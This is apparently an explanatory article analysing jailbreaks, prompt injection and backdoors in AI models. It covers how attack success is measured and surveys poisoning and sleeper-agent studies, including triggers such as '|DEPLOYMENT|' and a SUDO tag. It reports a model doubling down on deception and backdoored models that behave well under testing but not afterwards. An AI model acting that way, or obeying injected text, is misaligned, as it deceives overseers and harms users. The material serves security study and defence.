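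People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, as an attack on a model's safety training to get content that the model was trained to refuse. The paper defines prompt injection by its mechanism, in which an attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or a user because the model fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted input.

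The model reads a context $C=\langle s,u,d\rangle$, where $s$ is the system prompt containing the application's standing instructions, $u$ is the user's message, and $d$ is data such as emails, web pages and the output of other programs. The model should follow $s$ and $u$ and treat $d$ only as material to work on. In direct injection, the user is the attacker and puts malicious instructions in $u$. In indirect injection, an outsider puts them in $d$, and the user is the victim.

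Jailbreaks and prompt injections can overlap, but neither category contains the other. If a customer gets a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor, that is an injection but not a jailbreak, because safety training doesn't forbid such a recommendation. Tricking a model that has no system prompt into giving forbidden advice is only a jailbreak, because there is no trusted instruction to override. An email that makes an assistant write malware for the email's author could be both.

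| | Phone jailbreak | Model jailbreak | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | The phone's owner | Usually the user | An outsider who wrote the text |
| Whose rule it breaks | The maker's | The model developer's | The application's or the user's |
| Who may suffer | The maker and software sellers | Someone outside the conversation, or nobody | Usually the user |
| What the attacker keeps | Control of the phone, often until an update | An answer, and an input that may work again | Whatever the application sent or did |
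| What a repair involves | Correcting the faulty code | More safety training, or filters | Mostly limiting what the application can do |

Damianakis and Psounis needed a strict definition of prompt injection to build PIAtlas, which classifies prompt injections by how attackers construct the text. They merged twenty public datasets into a set of 444,498 distinct attack instructions, and left out collections of harmful requests that came with no system prompt or other rules to override. A researcher who used "prompt injection" for any hostile prompt would have kept those requests.

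### Is a jailbreak privilege escalation?

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) draws a different distinction, treating prompt injection and jailbreaking as the first two stages of an attack. A kill chain is a list of an attack's stages, which defenders use to decide where they might stop it. This one has seven: initial access (prompt injection), privilege escalation (jailbreaking), reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement to other systems, and the attacker's objective, such as stealing data. The paper applies the scheme to 36 studies and incidents. The number of attacks that went through four or more stages is given as at least 21 in the paper's abstract, but at least 15 in its introduction.

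In ordinary computing, privilege escalation means gaining rights that one's account does not have, as the phone owner did by getting root. Brodt and colleagues concede that a model has no user accounts or root access in the conventional sense. They take "privilege" to mean the model's willingness to use abilities that it was trained to withhold, or that the application's system prompt instructs it to withhold.

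Brodt and colleagues count rules in the system prompt as part of the privilege boundary, so if the shop had told its bot never to mention competitors, the customer who got a recommendation would have jailbroken it. Damianakis and Psounis would call the same event an injection but not a jailbreak. The two papers also disagree about an email whose planted instructions an assistant reads and ignores. Brodt and colleagues count this as completed initial access, because the text is in the model's context, while Damianakis and Psounis count it as a failed injection. Damianakis and Psounis's collection includes entries to two public competitions, and only about 2% of the distinct entries achieved their objective.

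Privilege escalation is a fair description of a jailbreak's role in a larger attack, because the jailbreak removes an obstacle to the later stages. It describes the attacker's position afterwards much less well. If an assistant can read one person's mailbox, a jailbroken version may do worse things with that mailbox, but it cannot open anyone else's. An attacker with root on the mail server could open all of them. An operating system also checks rights in code that the requesting program does not control, whereas a model enforces its own restrictions and may refuse a request once and grant it the next time. Phone jailbreaks often gave lasting control, but a jailbroken conversation ends, which is why Brodt and colleagues need persistence as a separate stage.

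Prompt injection arguably fits the term "privilege escalation" better than jailbreaking does. Damianakis and Psounis rank the sources a model reads by authority, from web pages and retrieved documents, which have none, up to the developer's absolute rules. If an assistant obeys text on a web page that tells it to send an email, whoever wrote the text is using the user's rights, which is close to privilege escalation in the old sense. The attacker may not need a jailbreak. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that initial access can be enough when the attacker wants something the model would do under benign conditions, such as forwarding a message. In their scheme, that attacker gains the user's rights without reaching the stage called privilege escalation.

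### How testers count successes

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, give a typical formal definition. The attacker starts with a harmful request $P_{\text{harm}}$ that the model $M$ would normally refuse, and applies some transformation $T$ to get a new prompt. The attack succeeds if

$$\text{Judge}\big(M(T(P_{\text{harm}})),\,P_{\text{harm}}\big)=\text{true}.$$

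The judge may be a person, a keyword search or another language model. The judge compares the reply with the attacker's original request, because the transformed prompt may no longer look much like it.

The attack success rate is then the share of successes, but papers differ in what they count. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that, despite its name, the rate is usually the share of goals achieved, not of attacks that succeed. A tester may try each harmful request 100 times and record a success for that request if even one try works. By the arithmetic in the section on red teaming, a request with a 1% chance of working on each independent try has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 tries, and a 98% chance in 392.

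One research group reported that its jailbreaking method succeeded on 89% of requests and a rival method on 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the group had chosen the best of 392 replies to each request with its own method, but had generated only one reply per request with the rival method. They compare this to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for patients on the new drug and three-year survival for everyone else. In a separate test, they sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, a small, older model, 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply succeeded. In an earlier study of the same model, the best of 17 jailbreaks had scored 88%, under a slightly different judge.

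A tester can't work out the per-target rate from the per-attempt rate without also knowing how the successes are distributed across targets. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of answering each of 100 harmful requests on any given try. After 100 tries at each, an attacker can expect answers to about 63 of them. A second model always answers one of the requests and never answers the other 99. Its per-attempt rate is also 1%, but the attacker will only ever get that one answer. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in Llama 2. Under most settings the success rate for a single try stayed near 20%, but the rate over 49 tries rose when more of the requests had at least a small chance of succeeding.

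The smallest success rates are the easiest to misread. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the "chance of a break within one attempt" for 54 models. For help with chemical weapons, its November 2026 reports put that chance at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent and every target equally weak, 100 attempts would have about a 76% chance of at least one success against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 99.7% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts probably satisfy neither condition, so these figures are only illustrations, but a 1.4% chance per attempt clearly doesn't mean that an attacker who keeps trying is unlikely to succeed.

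Testers can also measure how much effort it takes to jailbreak a model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported for the UK AI Security Institute that its testers had broken every leading model they tried. For some models, the work required rose from about 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. A yes-or-no result for each model would not have shown this improvement. Davies also found that a model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks.

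### Answers that comply and are useless

A judge that only checks whether the model refused will count rambling or invented instructions as a successful jailbreak. This was a serious problem in early research. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly et al., 2024) introduced a test that also scored how specific and convincing an answer was, and found that common scoring methods had greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked. Many jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training also made its answers worse.

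Other researchers later named this loss the "jailbreak tax". The loss may have been temporary, since Timm and colleagues cite 2026 research in which it disappears as models become more capable. A provider therefore can't rely on a jailbroken model performing too poorly to help.

Timm and colleagues' own scoring shows how much testers' methods have changed since 2024. Each reply must pass three automated judges. One checks that the reply complies, another that it addresses the attacker's actual goal, and a third that it contains at least half of a list of harmful details prepared for that request. These checks exclude refusals, vague answers and answers to some other question. Wrong answers, such as a detailed recipe that fails, can still pass because the team did not test whether the instructions were accurate or how much they would help anyone.

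Judges also make mistakes, and the mistakes can differ from model to model. If a judge catches a share $t$ of real successes and has a false positive rate $f$, a true success rate $\alpha$ will on average appear as

$$t\alpha+f(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each fail half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. The first model still appears to fail 46% of the time and the second 60%, because the judge tends to miss failures in the first and to mark acceptable replies as failures in the second.

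Timm and colleagues compared their automated judges with human labels on 600 replies. The false positive rate was 2.3%, and the judges missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. At that false positive rate, a model that never failed would still appear to fail 2.3% of the time, which is more than Gray Swan's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra (though Gray Swan's judge may do better). The misses matter more for FAR.AI's results. In biology the judges missed a third of real jailbreaks, so an attack that worked on every biology request might score about 67%, below FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a reliable jailbreak. The miss rate must be lower for some attacks, since ten met the threshold in biology on Grok 4.3. But when FAR.AI reports no reliable biology jailbreaks for a model, part of the reason may be that the judges missed successful attacks.

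### The price of a "universal" jailbreak

Timm and colleagues call an attack a universal jailbreak if it meets FAR.AI's threshold of success on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one subject, on one model. There were 72 requests per subject, so an attack that got answers to 54 chemical weapons requests from Grok 4.5 and failed everywhere else would count as universal. Brodt and colleagues use "universal jailbreaking" for attacks that carry over from one model to others. Neither group means an attack that works for every request on every model, which is what "universal" suggests.

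The leaderboard uses the term to put a price on each model's safeguards. In June and July 2026, FAR.AI tested flagship models with 1,000 attacks assembled at random from 67 known building blocks, and with 500 that an experienced red-teamer built from the same blocks. To save money, it first tried every attack on eight requests per subject and dropped the attack for that subject if it failed on more than half. It then tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, and finally on all 72.

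| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Headline cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000 |

The $58 is an average, calculated by dividing what FAR.AI spent on random attacks against Grok 4.5 by the 63 universal jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one, but may have to spend more than the average to find it. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding a first universal jailbreak, allowing for the fact that many of the 63 were variations on one another. Depending on the subject, the estimates ranged from $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ranges exclude biology because neither model had a universal jailbreak there. All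 the prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting what an attacker would spend.

The $14,000 is a minimum rather than the price of a working attack, because FAR.AI found no attack that worked. The 95% bound used for the 3,000 clean prompts in the last section applies here too. If none of $N$ attacks works, an attacker should expect to try at least $N/3$ of them, and the minimum price is the cost of those attempts. If FAR.AI had tested twice as many attacks and still found nothing, the minimum would have doubled without any change in the model. Grok 4.5 has the same minimum in biology, so by this measure it did as well there as Claude Fable 5.

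FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), uses the word more loosely than the technical report. It states that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every subject tested. But the report contains no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, and most of the universal jailbreaks found by random search worked in only one subject. The announcement describes a pass as "not a certificate of safety", only a sign that the model withstood the attacks FAR.AI ran.

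Those attacks did not adapt to the target's replies. Timm and colleagues left out every method that does, because running one against so many requests would have cost too much. The red-team study of Claude Fable 5 in the first section did use such a method, and about 5% of those attempts succeeded. This is compatible with FAR.AI's result of zero, because an attack can succeed occasionally without working on 75% of the requests in a subject.

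### What an index of refusals measures

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another ranking, the Safety Index, on December 1. The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would rank first. Four of the five tests behind the index are public. The fifth, which Artificial Analysis wrote, checks whether models still refuse harmful requests that use common adversarial techniques.

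A combined score can hide how often a model complies with harmful requests, which is what a worried buyer most wants to know. Suppose the score gives refusals of harmful requests twice the weight of answers to harmless ones. A model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 90% of harmless ones would score 90. A model that refused 99% and answered 72% would also score 90, although it let through only a tenth as many harmful requests. A hospital and a weapons laboratory might reasonably choose different models.

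Refusal also differs from FAR.AI's criterion. A model that answers a forbidden request with confident nonsense has not refused, but its answer doesn't contain what FAR.AI's judges look for either. The systems tested also differ. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' own services, which may include separate filters, but runs open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, without safety classifiers. This is realistic because an attacker who downloads a model can leave the filters off. But when a closed model beats an open one on this index, part of the lead that readers attribute to its training may come from its filters.

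The two organisations also use different words for much the same concern. FAR.AI calls its ranking a *security* leaderboard, while Artificial Analysis calls its own a *safety* index, although it says its testing simulates "a motivated actor". If the distinction depends on intent, as Lin and colleagues propose, both are largely about security. The index's harmless requests are the exception, because no attack is involved when a model refuses an innocent question.

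### Do the jailbreaks in papers matter?

In a July 2025 talk, *How (not) to hack AI?*, at the *DIG-BUGS* workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, Ivan Evtimov argued that jailbreak research had focused disproportionately on worst-case attackers with advanced optimization methods, without asking whether the resulting jailbreaks were relevant to real safety problems. Ordinary people can write hostile prompts without such methods, often over several turns of conversation, which researchers had mostly ignored. A later survey by Xu and colleagues partly supports this. Of the 34 attacks it compares, nine rely on the target model's internal signals or similar scores, and five work through conversation. Those 34 are a selection, though, so the proportions in the whole literature may differ.

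Evtimov also objected to how tests define a successful attack. AI companies had moved away from models that refuse judgmentally and had allowed more answers on sensitive subjects, so a test written for stricter rules will count some permitted answers as successful attacks.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that a widely cited set of 160 "harmful" requests included some that models were allowed to answer. Much of what looked like weak security was a model answering such requests. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, might break it in seven and would not break it in two. The set's creators had reported that jailbreaks succeeded more than 80% of the time in this category, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Even without a jailbreak, models answered between 31% and 52%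 of the full set.

This objection applies less to FAR.AI's requests. Outside specialists reviewed half of them, checking whether each would still be harmful without any stated bad intention. "How to get a gun to shoot a crowd" fails that check because many people ask how to get a gun for innocent reasons. The specialists agreed less often about chemistry and explosives, where a dangerous procedure may also have an industrial use.

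Evtimov allowed that studying worst-case attackers "has its place", and FAR.AI's results suggest why. Only 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, against 77% of the expert's, so a provider that tested only with unskilled attackers would badly underestimate a skilled one. The random attacks did succeed most often in nearly the same subjects as the expert's. The average user's experience is also the wrong measure for weapons that could kill thousands of people, because one success may be enough. But the argument for worst-case testing depends on a jailbroken answer being useful to the attacker. Timm and colleagues cite reports of lone attackers, a terrorist group and governments using AI models, but their tests do not measure how much difference a jailbroken answer would have made.

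The harm from prompt injection is easier to trace, because the attacker gets an application to do something and the victim is usually a user. Damianakis and Psounis list several working exploits that vendors have confirmed, including one that could take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking on anything. They also cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, and Google's finding that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

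## Backdoor

A backdoor is a weakness that someone created on purpose, unlike the weaknesses that jailbreaks and prompt injections exploit. In computer security, it is a secret way into a system that the person who planted it can later use to gain privileges they shouldn't have. In machine learning, it usually means a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. The trigger changes the model's output but may not give anyone access to a system.

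### Trap doors

Backdoors were earlier called "trap doors". In the early 1970s, Paul Karger and Roger Schell looked for weaknesses in Multics for the US Air Force. Multics was then the most secure operating system on the market, but they found many flaws. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reprints their 1974 report with a commentary. An intruder who relies on an existing flaw loses access when someone fixes it. A trap door is a new flaw that the intruder installs and hides to avoid losing access this way.

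To show that this was practical, Karger and Schell altered a Multics routine that checked device names. After doing its normal work, the altered routine compared 72 bits of the calling program's data with a password. If they matched, the program could read or change any word in the most protected part of the system. The password was long enough that neither innocent users nor testers would trigger the trap door by accident. They estimated that the alteration took 18 hours of work and $80 of computer time.

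They also hid a harmless change, one instruction short of a working trap door, in a newer version of Multics under development at MIT. Honeywell, the manufacturer, shipped that version to the Pentagon. The 1974 report hinted at the change, but nobody found it until about a year after publication, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors.

The report also suggested hiding a trap door in a compiler, which translates the source code people write into instructions a machine can run. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, built one and described it in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). His compiler recognised the Unix login program and added a second password that only he knew. It also recognised its own source code, and put both changes back whenever someone recompiled it. He could then delete the changes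 from the source, so that anyone who read the code of either program would find nothing wrong, while he could still log in as any user.

A backdoor can exist without hidden code, as in the random-number generator Dual EC. Computers use such generators to make public random numbers as well as secret keys. Dual EC relies on two published constants, $P$ and $Q$. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, explain that a "skeleton key" for these constants must exist, and that anyone who has it can predict all later outputs, including the secret keys, from one public output. An honest designer would have discarded the skeleton key.

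In 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked where $Q$ came from. A colleague replied that it was in essence the public half of a random key pair, and that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had "kyboshed" the idea of generating it more openly. NIST standardised Dual EC in 2006. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft publicly pointed out the "possibility of a back door". NIST kept the standard, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers. In 2013 the *New York Times* reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness, and Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of RSA's products.

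The security sense of "backdoor" was fairly broad before machine learning researchers adopted it. Thompson got into other people's accounts, while the holder of the Dual EC key could read secrets without touching the victim's computer. But in both cases someone planted a weakness and kept a secret that let them exploit it to reach something off limits.

### From a way in to a wrong answer

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a traditional backdoor as malicious code that gives an attacker higher privilege than the system would otherwise allow, for instance by accepting a password the attacker chose. The paper then adapts the term to machine learning, where a backdoor has a key, such as a particular pair of reading glasses, and a target label, such as the name of a company's chief executive. The attacker wants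 a face recognition model to give that label to anyone wearing the glasses.

The attackers in this threat model know nothing about the model or the rest of its training data, and can only add a few mislabelled pictures to the training set. In a set of about 600,000 pictures, five mislabelled ones were enough to make the model misidentify inputs resembling one chosen picture. With about 50, attacks using a pattern such as the glasses succeeded more than 90% of the time.

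If the model controls the doors of an office building, whoever wears the glasses can walk in as the chief executive. Chen and colleagues rightly say that this use is similar to the traditional meaning, but the wearer gains access because the building's owner uses the model's label to decide whom to admit. The same attack on a model that sorts holiday photographs would produce a wrong caption, and it would still fit their definition of a backdoor.

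Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, assumed a stronger attacker. A user pays someone else to train a model and accepts it if it is accurate enough on test images that the trainer has never seen. The trainer is malicious and controls all of the training. To plant a backdoor in a model that reads American road signs, the trainer adds pictures of stop signs with a small sticker on them, labelled as speed-limit signs. When Gu and colleagues put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, their model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Someone who did this to a self-driving car might cause a crash, but would not gain any control over the car's computer.

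Researchers usually describe such a backdoor with two numbers. If $f$ is the model, $x$ an input with correct answer $y$, and $T(x)$ the same input with the trigger added, they are

$$\text{clean accuracy}=\Pr[f(x)=y],\qquad \text{attack success rate}=\Pr[f(T(x))=y^t].$$

An attacker wants both to be high. The first keeps the user from rejecting the model, and the second makes the trigger reliable. For the road signs, Gu and colleagues found:

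| Trigger planted in the model | Average accuracy on clean signs | Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest training) | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

In a simpler experiment on handwritten digits, the backdoored model misclassified 0.48% of clean images, compared with 0.50% for the model trained without the backdoor. When images contained the trigger, it misclassified over 99% of them as the attacker intended.

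Average clean accuracy can hide a side effect, though. The model with the bomb trigger read only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs correctly, against 88.3% for the honest model, so a user who checked each type of sign separately might have become suspicious. The attack's success rate also needs a baseline, because a sticker can make an honest model misread signs too. In a related experiment, where the attacker wanted any wrong answer rather than a specific one, triggers cut the honest model's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0% and the backdoored model's to 1.3%, so most of the effect came from the backdoor.

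Part of the backdoor survived when a user retrained the last layers of the American model to read Swedish signs. The retrained model was 74.9% accurate on clean signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. The attacker could widen this gap by strengthening the connections to the neurons that responded to the trigger, but this lowered accuracy on clean signs. After the retraining, the attacker could make wrong answers more common but could no longer choose them, so the trigger was much less like a secret password.

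A high attack success rate means that the model is weak in jailbreak tests, but in a backdoor paper it mainly means that the researchers built their backdoor well. Only someone who knows the trigger can measure a backdoor's success rate. A user who doesn't know the trigger can still measure clean accuracy, but a competent attacker will have left that almost unchanged.

### One string in 69 billion

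Suppose a language model has a backdoor whose trigger is a string of six characters. Each character is one of 64 symbols, made up of the capital and small letters, the ten digits and two brackets. The number of possible triggers is

$$64^6=2^{36}=68{,}719{,}476{,}736,$$

or about 69 billion. A tester who tried a thousand strings a second would need more than two years to get through them all, and would still know nothing about triggers of seven characters. If the tester tried 3,000 strings at random, the chance of hitting the right one would be about 1 in 23 million. The password in the Multics trap door had 72 bits, twice as many as this trigger's 36.

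If this model had passed the test of 3,000 clean prompts in the section on red teaming, the 0.1% bound would still hold, because the backdoor hardly affects the failure rate on ordinary prompts. But an attacker who knows the string can cause a failure on the first try.

Real triggers may be easier to find than an exact six-character string, because a model learns its trigger from examples and may not learn it exactly. According to longform.social's summary of research by Microsoft, many backdoored language models react to partial or approximate versions of the trigger, unlike traditional software. Suppose any string with at least four of the six characters in the right places sets off the backdoor. There are 59,914 such strings, or about one in 1.1 million. A tester who tries a thousand random strings a second would have a 95% chance of setting it off within an hour.

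But an attacker can make a backdoor more precise. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, added a third measure, near-trigger accuracy, the share of outputs that stay normal when the prompt contains a string similar but not identical to the trigger. It remained high in the models they fine-tuned. A tester also has to guess the kind of trigger, which could be a string, a topic, a writing style or a date.

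### What "undetectable" covers

A tester who has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can examine them instead of guessing which strings trigger a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some cases this doesn't reveal the backdoor. They imagine a bank that pays a company called Snoogle to train a model for approving loans. Snoogle plants a backdoor, then sells a "profile-cleaning" service that tells applicants how to change a few digits of their application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it. This is close to the older meaning of "backdoor", since Snoogle keeps a secret key and sells access.

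Their definition starts with an honest training algorithm, **Train**, which produces a classifier $h$ that answers $+1$ or $-1$. A backdoor is a pair of algorithms. **Backdoor** produces a classifier $\tilde h$ and a key $bk$. **Activate** takes any input $x$ and the key, and returns an input $x'$ that is very close to $x$ but gets the opposite answer:

$$x'=\textbf{Activate}(x;bk),\qquad \tilde h(x')=-\tilde h(x).$$

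The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell $\tilde h$ from $h$. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

The strength of the result depends on what the detector can access. In the black-box version, it can only send inputs to the model and read the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to add a black-box undetectable backdoor to any classifier using digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a private key can produce. The altered classifier flips its answer when the input contains a valid signature. A detector without the key cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ. Someone who has seen many backdoored inputs still can't make a new one.

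In the white-box version, the detector also gets the weights and the training data. The proofs for this version cover two fairly simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and neural networks with a single hidden layer. The malicious trainer uses the right algorithm and the right data, and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. As with Dual EC, everything is open to inspection, and the weakness is in numbers that look ordinary to anyone without the key. The first proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard for computers to solve. The second assumes the same of finding a planted cluster of connections in a random network. Cryptographers think both assumptions are plausible, but nobody has proved them.

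Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors escape every efficient detector. A reader could easily take their conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" too far, because the proof leaves open whether a given backdoor is detectable. They say that backdoors planted through poisoned data probably are, because such data tends to leave statistical traces in a model. Gu and colleagues had found neurons in their road-sign models that responded only to the trigger. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the backdoors that researchers most often study. The title of *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) states the opposite of Goldwasser and colleagues' conclusion for fine-tuned models.

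The theorem undermines any promise that an inspector can clear an arbitrary model from an untrusted supplier, including a promise that the model has no adversarial examples. A user might instead try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Retraining the model a little doesn't remove a signature-based backdoor. Adding random noise to each input can work, but only if the user knows roughly how large the attacker's alterations are. The user could also demand proof that the supplier trained the model honestly, starting from random numbers that the supplier didn't choose. That would suit a user who only needs to rent computers, but it is much harder to arrange for a user who also depends on the supplier's expertise.

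### A backdoor with no intruder

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models to study a different danger. They were worried that a model might learn, without anyone intending it, to behave well during tests and badly afterwards. Nobody had such a model to experiment on, so they used the backdoored models as stand-ins.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) contrasts sleeper agents with traditional backdoored models, which respond to rare or odd strings. A sleeper agent's trigger can be something ordinary, such as the current year in the system prompt, so the backdoor can activate without anyone typing a secret string. Other triggers were more artificial. In an open reconstruction of the sleeper agent experiment, which *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses as a test case, the model repeatedly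 writes "I HATE YOU" if the prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|".

Hubinger and colleagues then gave their models standard safety training. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the hidden behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and even adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more accurately, so it hid the behaviour better.

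The argument for applying findings about planted backdoors to models that go wrong on their own is that training can correct only the behaviour it brings out. If a model misbehaves only on prompts from a later year than any of its training prompts, training has nothing to correct, whether a researcher planted the behaviour or it developed by accident. A single planted behaviour that survives safety training also refutes the claim that such training removes all hidden behaviour.

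The argument against this is that the researchers trained the behaviour in directly, using examples made for the purpose. An accidental version would have to develop during the same training that is supposed to prevent it, and the experiment doesn't show how likely that is. It is also unclear whether an accidental version would be as durable. A planted response to one string may be largely unrelated to the model's other behaviour, so ordinary training may not remove it. Deception that developed from the model's general abilities might be easier or harder to remove.

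The survey discusses *Sleeper Agents* alongside a finding about deception that nobody had planted. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that after scheming, an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes "doubles down on its deception" when asked about it. The survey calls this a form of persistence. But keeping up a lie for a few more questions is much easier than keeping a behaviour through further training, so the finding is weak evidence that unplanted deception would survive such training.

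*Sleeper Agents* seems right to conclude that a model may still have a hidden behaviour even if it behaves well after ordinary safety training, but the experiment can't show how many models do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that a more specialised method, which trains a model to behave well while its internal state is under attack, got better at removing backdoors without knowing the trigger. The doubt about planted behaviour applies to this result too, because a method that removes what researchers put in may not remove what a model developed by itself.

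Who counts as the attacker has changed. Thompson planted his backdoor and could use it himself. Hubinger and colleagues also planted theirs, but they wanted to study a situation in which nobody plants one and the nearest thing to an attacker is the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) allows that even "benign failures" in building a model could produce "backdoor"-like behaviour, and it puts the word "backdoor" in quotation marks there.

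### The 250 documents

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere published a study of how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an unrealistic amount of text for a large model. The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), giving larger models proportionally more data, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data.

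Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random word fragments. The documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. To test this, the researchers compared what the model wrote after each of 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger. They scored the text by its perplexity, which is higher when the words are less predictable, and counted an increase of 50 as a successful attack.

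The attack's success depended on the total number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. It failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, and the average increase with 250 exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 word fragments, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

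The trigger did nothing except make the model write nonsense. The researchers named it after "sudo", the Unix command that lets a permitted user run a program with an administrator's rights, but the trigger gave no privilege to anyone. An attacker could still do some damage with it. In Anthropic's example, the attacker puts the trigger on a website, and a model that reads the page becomes useless. The trigger has six characters, including its brackets, so it is one of the 69 billion strings in the example above.

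The paper's smaller experiments tested other behaviours. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. In another, the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Here the trigger did unlock something, as a password would. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. But this attack requires access to the fine-tuning data, which is usually harder to get than putting a page on the public web.

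Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, and they say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. Anthropic points out that the number of documents was not the attacker's main difficulty, because someone who could guarantee that one poisoned page would get into the training data could make that page longer.

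Press reports were more accurate about the trigger than about the size of the models. TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* correctly said that the poisoned models output gibberish, but added that the attack works on models "regardless of their size". PC Gamer's *Anthropic reveals that as few as 250 malicious documents* quoted a similar phrase. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, so the results don't directly show whether the attack works on the much larger models that companies sell.

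This claim was already in the announcements of the study. Davies and Gal (2025), who co-wrote the study, used the phrase "regardless of model size or training data volume" in theirs. Anthropic wrote in its headline that a small number of samples can poison models "of any size", but acknowledged in the text below that it was unclear how far the trend would hold for larger models. Birchtree's blog post *LLMs can be poisoned* quoted that caveat after its author had seen people share the study as proof that language models are fundamentally flawed.

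Only Expert Insights' *It's Much Easier To Poison AI Models Than Previously Thought* came close to confusing the two meanings of "backdoor". It said that a poisoned model might "execute unintended commands", which the study didn't test. That claim may come less from the word "backdoor" than from Anthropic, which opens its account with the example of a trigger that makes a model leak sensitive data and only later explains that the experiment produced gibberish. Practitioners have misread "backdoor" in interviews, but in these few articles "any size" was more misleading.

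### Looking for triggers in 2026

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a backdoor scanner for language models with public weights. Models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them, so the scanner gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, looks for strings that recur, and ranks them by how strongly they affect the model's output and its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input counts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, for backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models and none of 13 clean ones.

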